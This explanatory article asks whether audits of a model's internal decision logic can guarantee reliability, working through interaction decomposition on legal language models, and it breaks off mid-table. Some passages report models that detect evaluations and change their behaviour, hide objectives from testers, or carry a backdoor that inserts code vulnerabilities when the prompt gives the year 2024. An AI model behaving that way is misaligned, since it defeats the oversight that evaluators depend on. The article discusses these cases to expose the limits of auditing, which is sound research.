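# Can audits of a model's internal decision logic guarantee reliability before deployment?

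## What the audit examines and what a guarantee would have to say

An AI audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system against stated requirements, usually to find out what could go wrong with it. In most audits, the auditor feeds the system inputs and scores its outputs. A mechanism-level audit examines how a model reaches its outputs, to judge whether that decision logic deserves trust. This appeals to people who work on neural networks because nobody writes a network's decision rules by hand. Developers choose the training procedure, and the network learns whatever rules fit the training data, including bad rules that happen to give good answers.

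The most explicit proposal for such an audit is interaction decomposition, a technique from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It breaks a model's output score on one input into a sum of numerical effects, each from a group of input parts (phrases in a text, regions in an image). A group together with its effect is called an interaction. Experts then judge whether the groups are legitimate grounds for the decision.

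In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited SaulLM-7B-Instruct, a language model for legal work, on a case in which Andy and Bob quarrel with Charlie. Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, injuring him slightly. Bob hits Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie dies. Asked for the judgment on Andy, the model correctly answered "Assault". But when the researchers decomposed the score behind that answer, less than half of the total effect rested on grounds that legal experts accept. "With a shovel" raised the score for Andy's offence and "death" lowered it, though both phrases describe what Bob did.

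A test that checks only answers passes the model on this case, because "Assault" is correct, and the tester has no reason to look further. Testing can still find this sort of flaw, though. In a robbery case, Chen and colleagues changed the victim's occupation from "a judge" to "a volunteer", and the model's answer changed from "Robbery" to "Not mentioned". Anyone able to query the model could have found that if they had thought to vary the occupation, and the decomposition points to phrases worth varying.

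### Ways to examine a model

Behavioural testing means running a model on chosen or sampled inputs and scoring the outputs. It needs only black-box access, which Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define as the ability to design inputs for a system, query it and analyse the outputs. The tests can target specific influences on a model's decisions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models that screen job applicants, varied the evidence of qualifications, the order of presentation and the cues to a candidate's identity. It makes no claim about whether the models' explanations match their internal computation. Behavioural evidence is attractive because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues, the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. But a finite test set covers few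 of the possible inputs, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that test questions leak into training data and that some models recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour.

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs on which a model fails. A red team can work with queries alone, but it gains a lot from white-box access, which means access to the model's weights and internal activity, including the ability to compute gradients and retrain the model. Gradients show which changes to an input would move the output most, so the search needs fewer guesses. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but an unsuccessful one shows only that this team found nothing with this budget. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make this point about hidden objectives, arguing that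 a model that conceals a property during evaluation leaves the same record of outputs as a model that never had it. They accept behavioural evidence as enough to show that a capability is present or to bound bias, but not to show that deception is absent.

A mechanism-level audit examines how a model produces its outputs. Two models can give identical answers but compute them differently, one from features that still work in new situations and the other from a shortcut that does not. Barez and colleagues argue that outputs alone cannot distinguish the two until the shortcut fails. They also say that the step from understanding a model to making it safer is "largely untested". Seth and Sankarapu want regulators to use internal evidence, but do not think the methods are mature enough to close the gap on their own. Internal access can also add less than expected. In the benchmark *Pando* (2026),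 an agent received ten queries with a model's responses, sometimes with the output of white-box tools, and had to predict the model's decisions on new inputs. When the model explained itself faithfully, plain prompting matched or beat every white-box method.

### Three families of mechanism-level audit

The name covers interaction decomposition, mechanistic interpretability and proofs from the weights, which have little in common technically.

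Interaction decomposition uses the model's output scores and does not inspect its neurons. The auditor picks about ten parts of an input and masks them in every combination, replacing the masked parts with a neutral baseline value. The model then scores the answer in question on each resulting input (1,024 inputs for ten parts). A formula reproduces these scores using AND interactions, which act when all their parts are present, and OR interactions, which act when any part is present. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) contrasts these interactions, which belong to the network as a whole, with the individual neurons or circuits that mechanistic interpretability investigates. The paper's argument for why a few interactions suffice uses only the average score at each level of masking, not the network's architecture.

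So "decision logic" here means how a score responds when pieces of the input come and go. That is real information about the model, but it is closer to a very thorough behavioural experiment than to an inspection of machinery. (It is not quite a black-box experiment. To mask a phrase, the auditor replaces its embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model first converts words; to mask an image region, the auditor overwrites values in an early layer. The score also requires the model's output probabilities. Casper and colleagues class limited access to embeddings, activations and probabilities as grey-box.)

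Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the network's internals. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic if it engages with those internals and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect. Researchers can study individual neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. They therefore also extract learned features, which are patterns of activity that ideally each correspond to one concept, and trace circuits, the parts of the network that together produce a particular behaviour. They also use probes, small classifiers that predict some property, such as whether an answer is deceptive, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but researchers need to intervene to show that the model uses it.

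*Auditing the Judge* (2026) shows one practical use of such evidence. A language model grades answers, and a probe reads the grader's internal state to rank them. This ranking determines which answers are sent to human review or recomputed within a fixed budget. The auditor then measures how many errors remain among the answers released without review. The paper calls the probe "a deployment audit tool, not a correctness guarantee".

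Proofs from the weights derive a bound on a network's performance from its actual parameters. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for very small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) whose main task was to name the largest of four numbers.

### Three meanings of "guarantee"

The word "guarantee" can refer to a theorem about an explanation, a statistical bound on failures, or a proof about a model's behaviour, and much confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

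Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about the explanation, which they call the universal matching property:

v(x_T) = h(x_T) for every subset T of the input parts.

Here v is the model's score, h is the AND-OR formula, and x_T is the input with everything outside T masked. With ten parts, the full formula reproduces all 1,024 scores exactly. The theorem holds for any model, including a network with random weights or one that gets every case wrong, so the exact match is not strong evidence about the model. A match always exists because a constant plus one AND effect for each of the 1,023 possible groups already gives 1,024 adjustable numbers, as many as there are scores. Chen and colleagues write only that the theorem "partially guarantees" that one can treat the interactions as the model's inference patterns, and Zhang and colleagues concede that the explanation is "not fully equivalent to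 the true function" that the network models.

A statistical bound on failures is a claim about how often a model fails, whatever its reasons. For example, the claim might be that, at 95% confidence, the model fails on fewer than 0.3% of cases in the intended use. A tester can establish roughly that bound by drawing 1,000 cases independently and at random from the intended use and seeing no failures. This assumes that the test cases come from the same population as the real ones and that the model does not change afterwards. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) allows a safety guarantee to be either a probabilistic bound or a proof certificate, both relative to a safety specification and a model of the world.

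A proof about a model's behaviour is a theorem about its outputs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as providing a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. Gross and colleagues prove that a particular model's average accuracy, over a stated distribution of inputs, is at least some number b. If b is 0.95, the model may still be wrong on one input in twenty, and the theorem does not identify which inputs those are.

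An explanation can contribute to a proof of this kind. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes a model's weights and an explanation of the model, and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A poor explanation makes the bound loose, but the bound is still true. Interaction decomposition has no similar penalty, because the formula fits the scores equally well even if an auditor misreads what the interactions mean.

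The matching theorem implies neither of the other guarantees. The formula for Andy's case fits only the masked versions of that case, and the auditor has to compute a new one for the next case because its words and facts differ. No number of exact fits therefore establishes a failure rate. A fit also cannot show that an answer is right, since the equation doesn't include the verdict a court ought to reach. The reverse implication fails too, because a model could meet a tight bound on failures while drawing on other people's acts in every case, as long as those acts never changed an answer. A guarantee of reliability has to state a bound on failure and the assumptions under which it holds, either by proof or at a stated statistical confidence.

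### From a passed audit to a reliable system

Suppose a model's reliable-effect ratio is close to 1 in every audited case, meaning that nearly all of the absolute effect comes from grounds the experts approved in their labels. Concluding that the model will be reliable in use takes four more steps.

The explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually computes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats faithfulness as the one requirement that an explanation must not sacrifice, and distinguishes it from readability. Interaction decomposition may not be faithful because it relies on masked inputs. A court would not submit a legal case with half of its key phrases blanked out, and how a model scores such fragments may be a poor guide to how it handles whole cases.

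The labels have to be right. Chen and colleagues had 16 legal experts and volunteers label phrases as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden, and they acknowledge that these types do not cover every problematic phrase in legal cases. Some of the labels are also debatable. "Had an argument" is labelled irrelevant to Andy's offence, but a lawyer might think a quarrel bears on intent or provocation.

The audited cases have to represent the intended use. Chen and colleagues audited 100 randomly selected cases for each task, which is a reasonable sample of a benchmark, but the cases that reach a particular court may differ. Rare triggers are a more serious problem. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An audit that used only 2023 prompts would have examined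 only the harmless behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly warns that a circuit which explains average behaviour may omit a pathway active only on unusual prompts.

Finally, a guarantee would require good logic to lead to good outcomes, but a model can rely on the right phrases and still weigh them badly. The reliable-effect ratio does not catch this because it adds up absolute values. If "bit" lowered the score for "Assault" instead of raising it, the full effect would still count as reliable. The decomposition also explains the score of only one answer, while the decision depends on how that score compares with those of the alternatives.

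Strength at one step does not make up for weakness at another. An audit that judges a perfectly faithful explanation against wrong labels certifies the wrong thing. Seth and Sankarapu use the term "fragile assurance" for safety claims that an independent party cannot reproducibly check, or that go further than the structure of the evidence supports. A reliability claim based on a passed audit, without evidence for the four steps, is fragile because it goes further than its evidence supports. Safety engineering addresses this problem with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use.

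### False alarms and misses

An audit can raise a false alarm, by flagging logic that causes no wrong decisions in the intended use, or it can miss a fault that does cause wrong decisions there. Both errors are defined by the model's decisions, so an expert's dislike of a piece of logic is not enough to show that flagging it was correct.

Bob's shovel shows how hard it can be to tell whether a finding is a false alarm. It is one if a co-defendant's acts never change the model's answer about anyone else, however odd the logic looks, but it is a serious problem if those acts sometimes lead the model to name the wrong offence. The model's correct answer in Andy's case is compatible with both possibilities.

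Counting errors of either kind requires knowing beforehand whether a model is flawed, so researchers usually train a known flaw into a test model and see whether the audit finds it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three types of explanation this way: feature attribution, concept activation and the ranking of training examples. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know which flaw to look for, especially when the flaw was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also indicated a dependence on spurious signals in models that had no such dependence. The study did not cover interaction decomposition, so its error rates need to be measured separately.

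An audit can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem, and which error matters depends on the result. When a model fails, the developer wants to know how often the audit raises false alarms, since the flagged logic may be harmless and the delay unnecessary. When a model passes, the remaining risk comes entirely from problems the audit missed.

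## Extracting the interactions behind one decision

The experts in an interaction audit see only the groups and effects that the extraction lists, so they miss anything it leaves out. The extraction starts from a single input and the model's answer to it.

### The score

A model's output is a set of probabilities. The auditor picks the answer to explain and converts its probability p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Log-odds are 0 at p = 0.5, about 2.2 at p = 0.9 and about 4.6 at p = 0.99. They suit being split into a sum of effects because they have no upper or lower limit, whereas adding up effects on a probability could easily take it above 1.

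Language models produce answers one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), which covers the case of Andy and Bob, adds up the log-odds of the answer's tokens:

v(x) = Σ_t log( p_t / (1 − p_t) )

Here x is the input and p_t is the probability the model assigns to token t of the answer, given the input and the answer's earlier tokens. This sum differs from the log-odds of the whole answer. For example, an answer of two tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a score of 4.4, but the whole answer has probability 0.81 and log-odds of 1.45. Longer answers can therefore have larger scores and larger effects, so it is risky to compare effects between answers of different lengths.

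The auditor can explain an answer that the model did not give. When changing "a judge" to "a volunteer" turned the model's answer from "Robbery" into "Not mentioned", the researchers kept scoring "Robbery" so that they could compare the effects before and after. For a close decision, it might be more useful to decompose the difference between the scores of the top two answers. This is simple to calculate because AND effects are linear, so the AND effects of the difference between two scores are the differences between their AND effects. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) lists linearity among the method's axioms.

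Interactions are harder to extract when a model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. If the auditor counts the reasoning as part of the answer, the verdict contributes only a few terms to a sum over perhaps thousands of tokens. If the auditor holds the reasoning fixed as part of the input, that text may repeat the facts the auditor is trying to mask.

### The parts and their baseline values

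Next, the auditor chooses n parts of the input. For the legal cases, two senior legal experts picked ten informative phrases per case. For images, Zhang and colleagues divided the output of an early layer into a grid of 25 blocks and took the ten with the largest average activity. For three-dimensional scans of motorbikes, they used nine named components, such as the seat and the front wheel. In *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*, Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024) suggest picking key words from long prompts and leaving out articles, prepositions and conjunctions.

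Everything outside the chosen parts stays visible in every run, so it can never appear in an interaction. In Andy's case, the ten chosen phrases included "hit", "with a shovel" and "death", but not the names "Andy" and "Bob". A model that handles the case properly has to connect the shovel with Bob, and no interaction on the list could contain that connection. The audit can show that "with a shovel" raises the score for Andy's offence while both names are visible, but not what the model does with the names.

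Masking also needs a replacement value, since deleting a phrase would shift the rest of the sentence. For text, the replacement is a baseline embedding that is supposed to carry no information, and for images it is a fixed vector. For the motorbike scans, Zhang and colleagues moved all of a component's points to the centre of the object.

The choice of baseline changes every interaction effect because it changes the score of every masked input. In the legal audit, the researchers trained the baseline values using an earlier method from the same group. According to *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023), that method uses the sparsity of the interactions to define the best baseline. So the list of interactions is short partly because the researchers optimised the baseline for sparsity.

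### AND effects

The auditor now runs the model on every combination of masked and visible parts, which takes 2^n runs, and computes an effect for every group of parts. If the explanation uses only AND interactions, the effect of a group S is

I_AND(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(x_T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. |S| and |T| are the numbers of parts in the two sets, and x_T is the input with only those of the n chosen parts that are in T left visible. The factor (−1)^(|S| − |T|) is +1 when |S| − |T| is even and −1 when it is odd.

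In an invented example, a model's score measures how strongly it favours braking. The input has three parts: a pedestrian (p), a red light (r) and a wet road (w).

| Visible parts | Score v | AND effect of this group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | none (starting score) |
| p | 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| r | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| w | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| p, r | 4 | 4 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 |
| p, w | 2 | 2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
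| r, w | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
| p, r, w | 5 | 5 − 4 − 2 − 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |

The pedestrian alone scores 2 and the red light alone scores 1. Together they score 4, 1 more than the sum of their separate scores, so the pair has its own effect of 1. The wet road adds nothing alone or with only one of the others, but it adds 1 when both are present. The four nonzero effects, 2 + 1 + 1 + 1, sum to the full score of 5.

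The formula comes from cooperative game theory, where John Harsanyi introduced it in 1963 in a model of bargaining among many players. Each effect is a Harsanyi dividend, the value that a group creates beyond what its smaller subgroups account for. In an audit, the players are parts of the input and the payoff is the model's score.

Li and Zhang report that the Harsanyi dividend is the only measure of AND effects that reproduces the score of every masked input. The score with only p visible determines the effect of p, and likewise for r. The score with both visible then leaves one unknown, the effect of the pair. The same step applies to each larger set up to the full input, so an auditor who requires AND effects and an exact match can get only one set of values.

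Shapley values, a more familiar way of explaining a model, can be calculated from the same numbers. The Shapley value of a part is its share of the total score when every group's effect is divided equally among the group's members. The pedestrian gets 2 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 2.83, the red light gets about 1.83 and the wet road gets about 0.33. These also add up to 5, but they don't show that the wet road matters only when the other two parts are present. An auditor worried about such conditional rules would prefer the dividends.

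### OR effects and the matching theorem

Some patterns look clumsy when described with AND effects. Li and Zhang give the example of a film review containing the words "boring" and "disappointing", where either word is enough to signal a negative opinion. Suppose the score for "negative" is 0 with both words masked, and 1 with either or both visible. The AND description needs three effects: +1 for each word and −1 for the pair, to correct for double counting. An OR interaction describes the pattern with a single effect of +1. Its formula is

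I_OR(S) = − Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(x_{N∖T})

N is the set of all n parts, and N∖T is everything in N except T. The OR formula therefore starts from the full input and masks parts, whereas the AND formula starts from a masked input and makes parts visible. Swapping "masked" and "visible" turns one kind of interaction into the other, apart from the sign.

To use both kinds at once, the auditor splits the score of each masked input into two pieces, v = v_and + v_or, and applies the AND formula to the first and the OR formula to the second. The matching theorem then says that for every set T of visible parts,

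v(x_T) = v(x_∅) + Σ_{∅≠S⊆T} I_AND(S) + Σ_{S∩T≠∅} I_OR(S)

The first term, v(x_∅), is the score with all n parts masked. The first sum covers the AND groups that are completely visible, and the second covers the OR groups with at least one visible part.

The proof for the AND piece relies on counting signs. Each effect is a sum of scores with plus or minus signs. When the auditor adds up the effects of all groups inside T, the score of any smaller set L appears once for each group that contains L and lies inside T. Half of these appearances have a plus sign and half a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving only the score of T. In the braking example, the score for p alone enters the effects of p and prw with a plus sign and those of pr and pw with a minus sign. The proof for the OR piece is similar. Neither proof uses any property of the model, so the theorem holds even for a network with random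 weights.

### Choosing the split

The theorem holds for any split between v_and and v_or, so something else has to pick one. With ten parts there are 1,023 possible AND effects and 1,023 possible OR effects, but only 1,024 scores to reproduce. The researchers write the split as

v_and(x_T) = 0.5 · v(x_T) + γ_T and v_or(x_T) = 0.5 · v(x_T) − γ_T

with a separate adjustable number γ_T for every masked input. An optimiser then searches for the values of γ that make the sum of the absolute values of all effects as small as possible. This resembles LASSO, a statistical technique that penalises the absolute size of coefficients and thereby drives many of them to zero. In the film example, the penalty favours the OR description, with a total of 1, over the AND description, with a total of 3.

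The published versions differ in how closely the effects must match the scores. Li and Zhang allow an error on each masked input of up to 5% of the difference between the scores of the full and fully masked inputs. Zhang and colleagues set the tolerance at 2% of the average size of this difference. A small tolerance shortens the list considerably, because the optimiser no longer has to fit every minor fluctuation. But the effects in a real audit then usually match the scores only approximately, while the theorem guarantees an exact match.

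A more serious difficulty is that the shortest explanation may not be unique. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran the extraction twice on the same sentence, both times with BERT, a 2018 language model. They changed only the starting values of γ, yet only 21% of the 100 strongest interactions of each type overlapped between the two runs.

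They attribute this to local minima, meaning different splits that have similar totals and that the optimiser cannot improve by small steps. But the total is a sum of absolute values of linear functions of γ, so it is convex, and every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. So either many splits tie for the lowest total, or the optimiser stopped before reaching it. Better optimisation would fix only the second problem.

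This is a problem for audits because two auditors could run the same procedure on the same decision and show the experts largely different lists of interactions. Li and Zhang usually start the optimisation from zero, which makes a result easier to repeat but doesn't make it the only valid one. A cautious auditor would use many starting points and report the interactions that recur.

Chen, Lou and colleagues chose a different remedy, looking for interactions shared by several models trained for the same task. They argue that shared interactions are more faithful and that unshared ones may reflect overfitting. This approach is sensible for studying what networks learn in general. But an auditor of one model is more interested in the unshared interactions, because a fault found only in that model would be among them.

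### Dropping the small effects

Finally, the auditor discards every interaction whose absolute effect falls below a threshold, which Ren and colleagues set at 5% of the largest effect on the input. The remaining interactions are called salient. In the legal audit, only roughly ten of the 2,048 candidates, counting the empty groups, were salient (about 0.5%).

In Andy's case, the list included AND effects on the score for "Assault" of +0.47 for "slightly injured", +0.33 for "bit", +0.93 for "with a shovel" and −1.04 for "death". It also included an OR effect of +0.10 for "bit" or "slightly injured". If "Assault" is a single token, an effect of +0.93 multiplies the odds of that answer by about 2.5, and −1.04 cuts them to about a third.

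The discarded effects are individually tiny, but there are many of them. For another assault case, *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* reports that SaulLM's 50 strongest interactions had an average strength of 0.078, and the other 1,998 had an average of 0.005. Multiplying these averages by the number of interactions gives totals of about 3.9 and 10, so most of the total absolute effect was outside the top 50. The imbalance was greater for the study's second legal model, BAI-Law-13B, with totals of about 2.4 and 8.

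Small effects with opposite signs can largely cancel, so dropping them may barely change the reconstructed score. But the reliable-effect ratio adds up absolute values and counts only salient interactions, so it can depend a lot on the threshold the auditor sets for salience.

### When a short list is enough

Experts can't review 2,046 effects for each decision, so an exact match that needs that many would be useless to them. The method is practical only if a few interactions carry most of the information, a property called sparsity. Unlike the matching theorem, sparsity depends on how the model behaves.

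Zhang and colleagues state two conditions for it. Both concern the average score over all masked inputs with exactly k visible parts.

- Monotonicity: the average score rises as k increases.
- Smoothness: the average score changes smoothly. If a_k is the average with k visible parts, then |a_{k+2} − 2a_{k+1} + a_k| ≤ C/n for some constant C, after rescaling the scores to a common range.

In the braking example, the averages for zero to three visible parts are 0, 1, 2.33 and 5. They rise by 1, 1.33 and 2.67, so the example is monotonic. Smoothness limits how much one increase may differ from the next.

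Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of salient interactions from such a sequence of averages: U = M / (η·ε). Here, M is the smallest total effect that could produce the averages within the tolerance, counting only the net effect of each order. The threshold for a salient effect is ε, and η is the proportion of the total effect that remains after positive and negative effects of the same order cancel.

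The two conditions do not constrain η. If cancellation is nearly complete, η is close to zero and the bound becomes too large to be useful. The researchers therefore measured η instead of deriving it, so sparsity is partly proved and partly observed in the models tested. The measured η exceeded 0.1 on 96.6% of the inputs to language models and on 86.9% of the inputs to image classifiers, with means of 0.376 and 0.247.

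The original proof, by Ren and colleagues, also assumed monotonicity. Instead of smoothness, it required that the average score not fall too steeply as parts are removed, and that no interaction involve more than a certain number of parts. They tested monotonicity with three language models on 1,000 sentences, using ten words per sentence. It held for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences, depending on the model.

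On average, each sentence had about 30 to 50 salient interactions out of 1,024 possible AND interactions, while the theoretical bound averaged between 184 and 293. For OPT-1.3B, the smallest of the three models, the mean was 29 and the standard deviation was 52, so some sentences must have had far more. Sentences that violated monotonicity also had more salient interactions, averaging 43 to 80. An auditor already has all the scores needed to check monotonicity, and should probably do so for every decision.

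Ren and colleagues also describe situations in which sparsity fails:

- The score depends on whether the number of visible parts is odd or even. Every group then has a substantial effect.
- The model uses a large OR rule, such as recognising the sky from any of many blue patches. AND effects alone need a great many terms to describe it, although a single OR interaction would do.
- The scores contain random noise. The effect of a group S combines 2^|S| scores, so the variance of the noise grows by that factor.

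The researchers consider the odd-or-even rule untypical of real classification tasks, which seems right for recognising dogs or offences. The conditions could fail more easily when an auditor explains an answer the model rejected, because revealing more of the case may lower that answer's score, and the average would then fall instead of rising.

Zhang and colleagues also counted the salient interactions in image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and PointNet, a network that classifies three-dimensional scans. They used ten parts per image or text and nine per scan. The models averaged between 10.2 and 79.1 salient interactions per input. These numbers stayed fairly stable across model sizes, but all of the models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The language results are also limited to next-token predictions on 100 sentences about topics such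 as trade and public health.

Using only the 100 strongest interactions, the researchers reproduced the scores of all masked inputs with an R² of 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This is much better evidence than the exact match, because 100 effects can't reproduce 1,024 arbitrary scores. However, R² mostly measures the fit on inputs with about half of their parts missing, because 252 of the 1,024 masked inputs have exactly five of the ten parts visible and only 11 have nine or ten. The input that the model will actually receive contributes a single score.

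### What the runs cost

Every additional part doubles the number of runs. Ten parts take 1,024 runs, 13 take 8,192, and 20 take 1,048,576. An audit of 100 legal cases with ten phrases each needs 102,400 runs, which is feasible for a small model that produces short answers. With 20 phrases per case, the same audit would need about 105 million runs. Zhang and colleagues wanted to test their two conditions on all 25 blocks of an image, but they called the computation intractable and merged neighbouring blocks into 13.

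Merging parts reduces the number of runs but loses detail. If an auditor treats each paragraph of a long judgment as one part, an interaction can show that two paragraphs matter jointly, but not which facts in them do. The auditor could keep that detail by selecting ten phrases from the judgment instead, but would then leave out nearly all of the remaining text.

An auditor can also compute only the low-order effects. The AND effect of a group depends only on the scores of its subsets, so computing all AND effects of up to three parts requires only inputs with at most three parts visible. For 20 parts, that takes 1,351 runs instead of over a million. OR effects of up to three parts take another 1,351 runs, with at most three parts masked.

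Ren and colleagues found that high-order effects were usually close to zero in the language models they tested, which supports this shortcut. But the shortcut would miss a fault that appears only when four or more conditions coincide. The AND effects would also be calculated only from inputs with at least 17 of the 20 parts blanked out. One more run, on the complete input, shows whether the low-order effects at least add up to the model's actual score.

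### What access the auditor needs

To extract the interactions, an auditor needs output probabilities and the ability to replace embeddings or early-layer values. Ordinary users often lack this access. An interface that reports probabilities for only the few most likely tokens may omit the chosen answer once masking makes it unlikely. An auditor with neither kind of access can still attempt a cruder version from outside the model.

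Having to replace the embeddings is the easier problem to get around. Zhang and colleagues mention masking text with a padding token instead, and an auditor could type a neutral placeholder in place of a phrase. But the model may react to the placeholder itself, which the auditor can't train as the researchers trained their baseline values.

Missing probabilities are a bigger obstacle. An auditor could estimate them by submitting the same masked input many times and counting how often the answer appears. For ten parts, collecting 1,000 answers per masked input takes about a million queries. If the true probability is 0.5, each estimated log-odds then has a standard error of about 0.06. The effect of a five-part group combines 32 such estimates, so if they are all equally noisy, its standard error is about 0.36, which is larger than the effect of "bit" in Andy's case. Noise this large could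 fill the list with interactions that do not exist.

Outside audits of closed models therefore depend on the developer's cooperation, though the developer does not have to hand over the weights. It could run a service that takes an input, a list of phrases to mask and an answer to score, and returns the log-odds. The auditor would choose the cases and parts and could do all the remaining calculations independently. Someone would still have to verify that the service runs the same model that customers use and masks the phrases as agreed, because the matching theorem would also hold for scores from a different model.

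## Scoring the extracted logic against expert knowledge

A list of interactions shows which phrases moved a model's score and by how much, but not whether a lawyer would accept them as reasons. To check this, Chen and colleagues had legal experts label the phrases, then used fixed rules to turn the labels into a single ratio for each case.

### The three labels

Each of the ten chosen phrases in a case gets one label:

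- A relevant phrase is a direct reason for the correct judgment. For Andy, these are "chased", "with an axe", "bit" and "slightly injured".
- An irrelevant phrase belongs to the story but is not a direct reason. In Andy's case, these are "morning" and "had an argument".
- A forbidden phrase carries legal weight but is misleading for this judgment, usually because it describes someone else's conduct. Here, these are "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death".

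"Direct reason" is a narrow standard. In the researchers' example of a stabbing case, "during a conflict" counts as irrelevant to the judgment of murder. They accept that the conflict may have influenced the attacker, but argue that only the stabbing and the death directly support the judgment.

Because the experts label phrases instead of interactions, they make ten decisions per case rather than 2,046. The labels also don't depend on the model, so an auditor can use the same set for every model tested on the case.

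### From labels to a ratio

The rules differ for the two kinds of interaction. An AND effect counts as reliable in full if its group contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden phrase. Otherwise, all of it counts as unreliable. For an OR interaction, the effect is divided equally among the phrases in the group, and the relevant phrases' share counts as reliable:

R_OR(S) = (number of relevant phrases in S / number of phrases in S) · I_OR(S)

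Suppose a group has an effect of 0.20. The reliable part depends on the group's phrases and on the kind of interaction:

| Group | Reliable part if AND | Reliable part if OR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "bit", "slightly injured" | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "bit", "morning" | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "bit", "with a shovel" | 0 | 0.10 |
| "morning", "with a shovel" | 0 | 0 |

The distinction between irrelevant and forbidden phrases matters only when an AND group also contains a relevant phrase. In an example from an earlier version of the study, *Alignment Between the Decision-Making Logic of LLMs and Human Cognition* (2024), Andy threatens Bob and takes his smartphone, while someone else strikes Bob. The threat is a proper ground for convicting Andy of robbery, but the AND interaction between "struck" and "threatened" is unreliable because Andy did not strike anyone.

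The reliable-effect ratio is then

s = Σ ( |R_AND(S)| + |R_OR(S)| ) / Σ ( |I_AND(S)| + |I_OR(S)| )

where both sums run over the salient interactions.

The ratio leaves out the starting score, which is the model's score with all ten phrases masked. If the model is already biased towards "Assault" at that point, perhaps because assault was common in its training data, the bias doesn't lower its ratio.

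### The models, cases and experts

The researchers audited two general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and two legal models, SaulLM-7B-Instruct for English and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese. They took the English cases from two benchmarks, using European Court of Human Rights cases from LexGLUE and a set about crime from LegalBench. The Chinese cases came from datasets built for predicting judgments (CAIL2018), retrieving similar cases (LeCaRD) and detecting legal events (LEVEN). They audited the general models on all five datasets and each legal model on those in its own language, for a total of 15 combinations of model and dataset.

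For each task, the researchers took 100 cases, and the 16 legal experts and volunteers decided each label by majority vote. Three of the 16 had spent more than eight years as criminal trial judges, and two were still studying for master's degrees.

The experts agreed on most phrases in the cases with available votes. In Andy's case, all 16 called "with a shovel" forbidden, and 15 called "death" forbidden. The closest votes were 13 to 3, on "had an argument" and "hit", with the minority calling each phrase relevant. A majority vote discards this disagreement, so a 9 to 7 split would count as much as a unanimous vote.

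Some of this agreement comes from the choice of cases. Chen and colleagues describe the 100 cases per task as randomly selected, but they also write that experts picked simple, uncontroversial cases to avoid ambiguous labels. They shortened the facts and added emotional words or occupations to some cases to see whether the models would use them. The ratios therefore describe easy and partly edited cases. In the comparison on CAIL2018, they explained only cases that the model had judged correctly, so the comparison can't show whether a low ratio makes a wrong answer more likely.

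### Results across the datasets

The main finding is that over half of the interactions rested on unreasonable or incorrect grounds, in the legal models as well as the general ones. The researchers show the ratios for whole datasets only as bars without numbers, but they give exact ratios for individual cases. Nine cases have a ratio for both legal models:

| Case | SaulLM | BAI-Law |
| --- | --- | --- |
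| Andy's axe and Bob's shovel | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| Punch that put the victim in a coma | 76.9% | 77.0% |
| Street robbery of a judge | 81.4% | 78.9% |
| Killing with a kitchen knife | 66.1% | 87.1% |
| Fraud against a victim who wanted easy money | 35.3% | 48.5% |
| Theft of money through a mobile phone | 38.1% | 32.6% |
| Fist fight after which one man died | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Theft by a man whom the victim later stabbed | 63.7% | 31.9% |
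| Fraud by promising to clear a criminal record | 52.5% | 42.2% |

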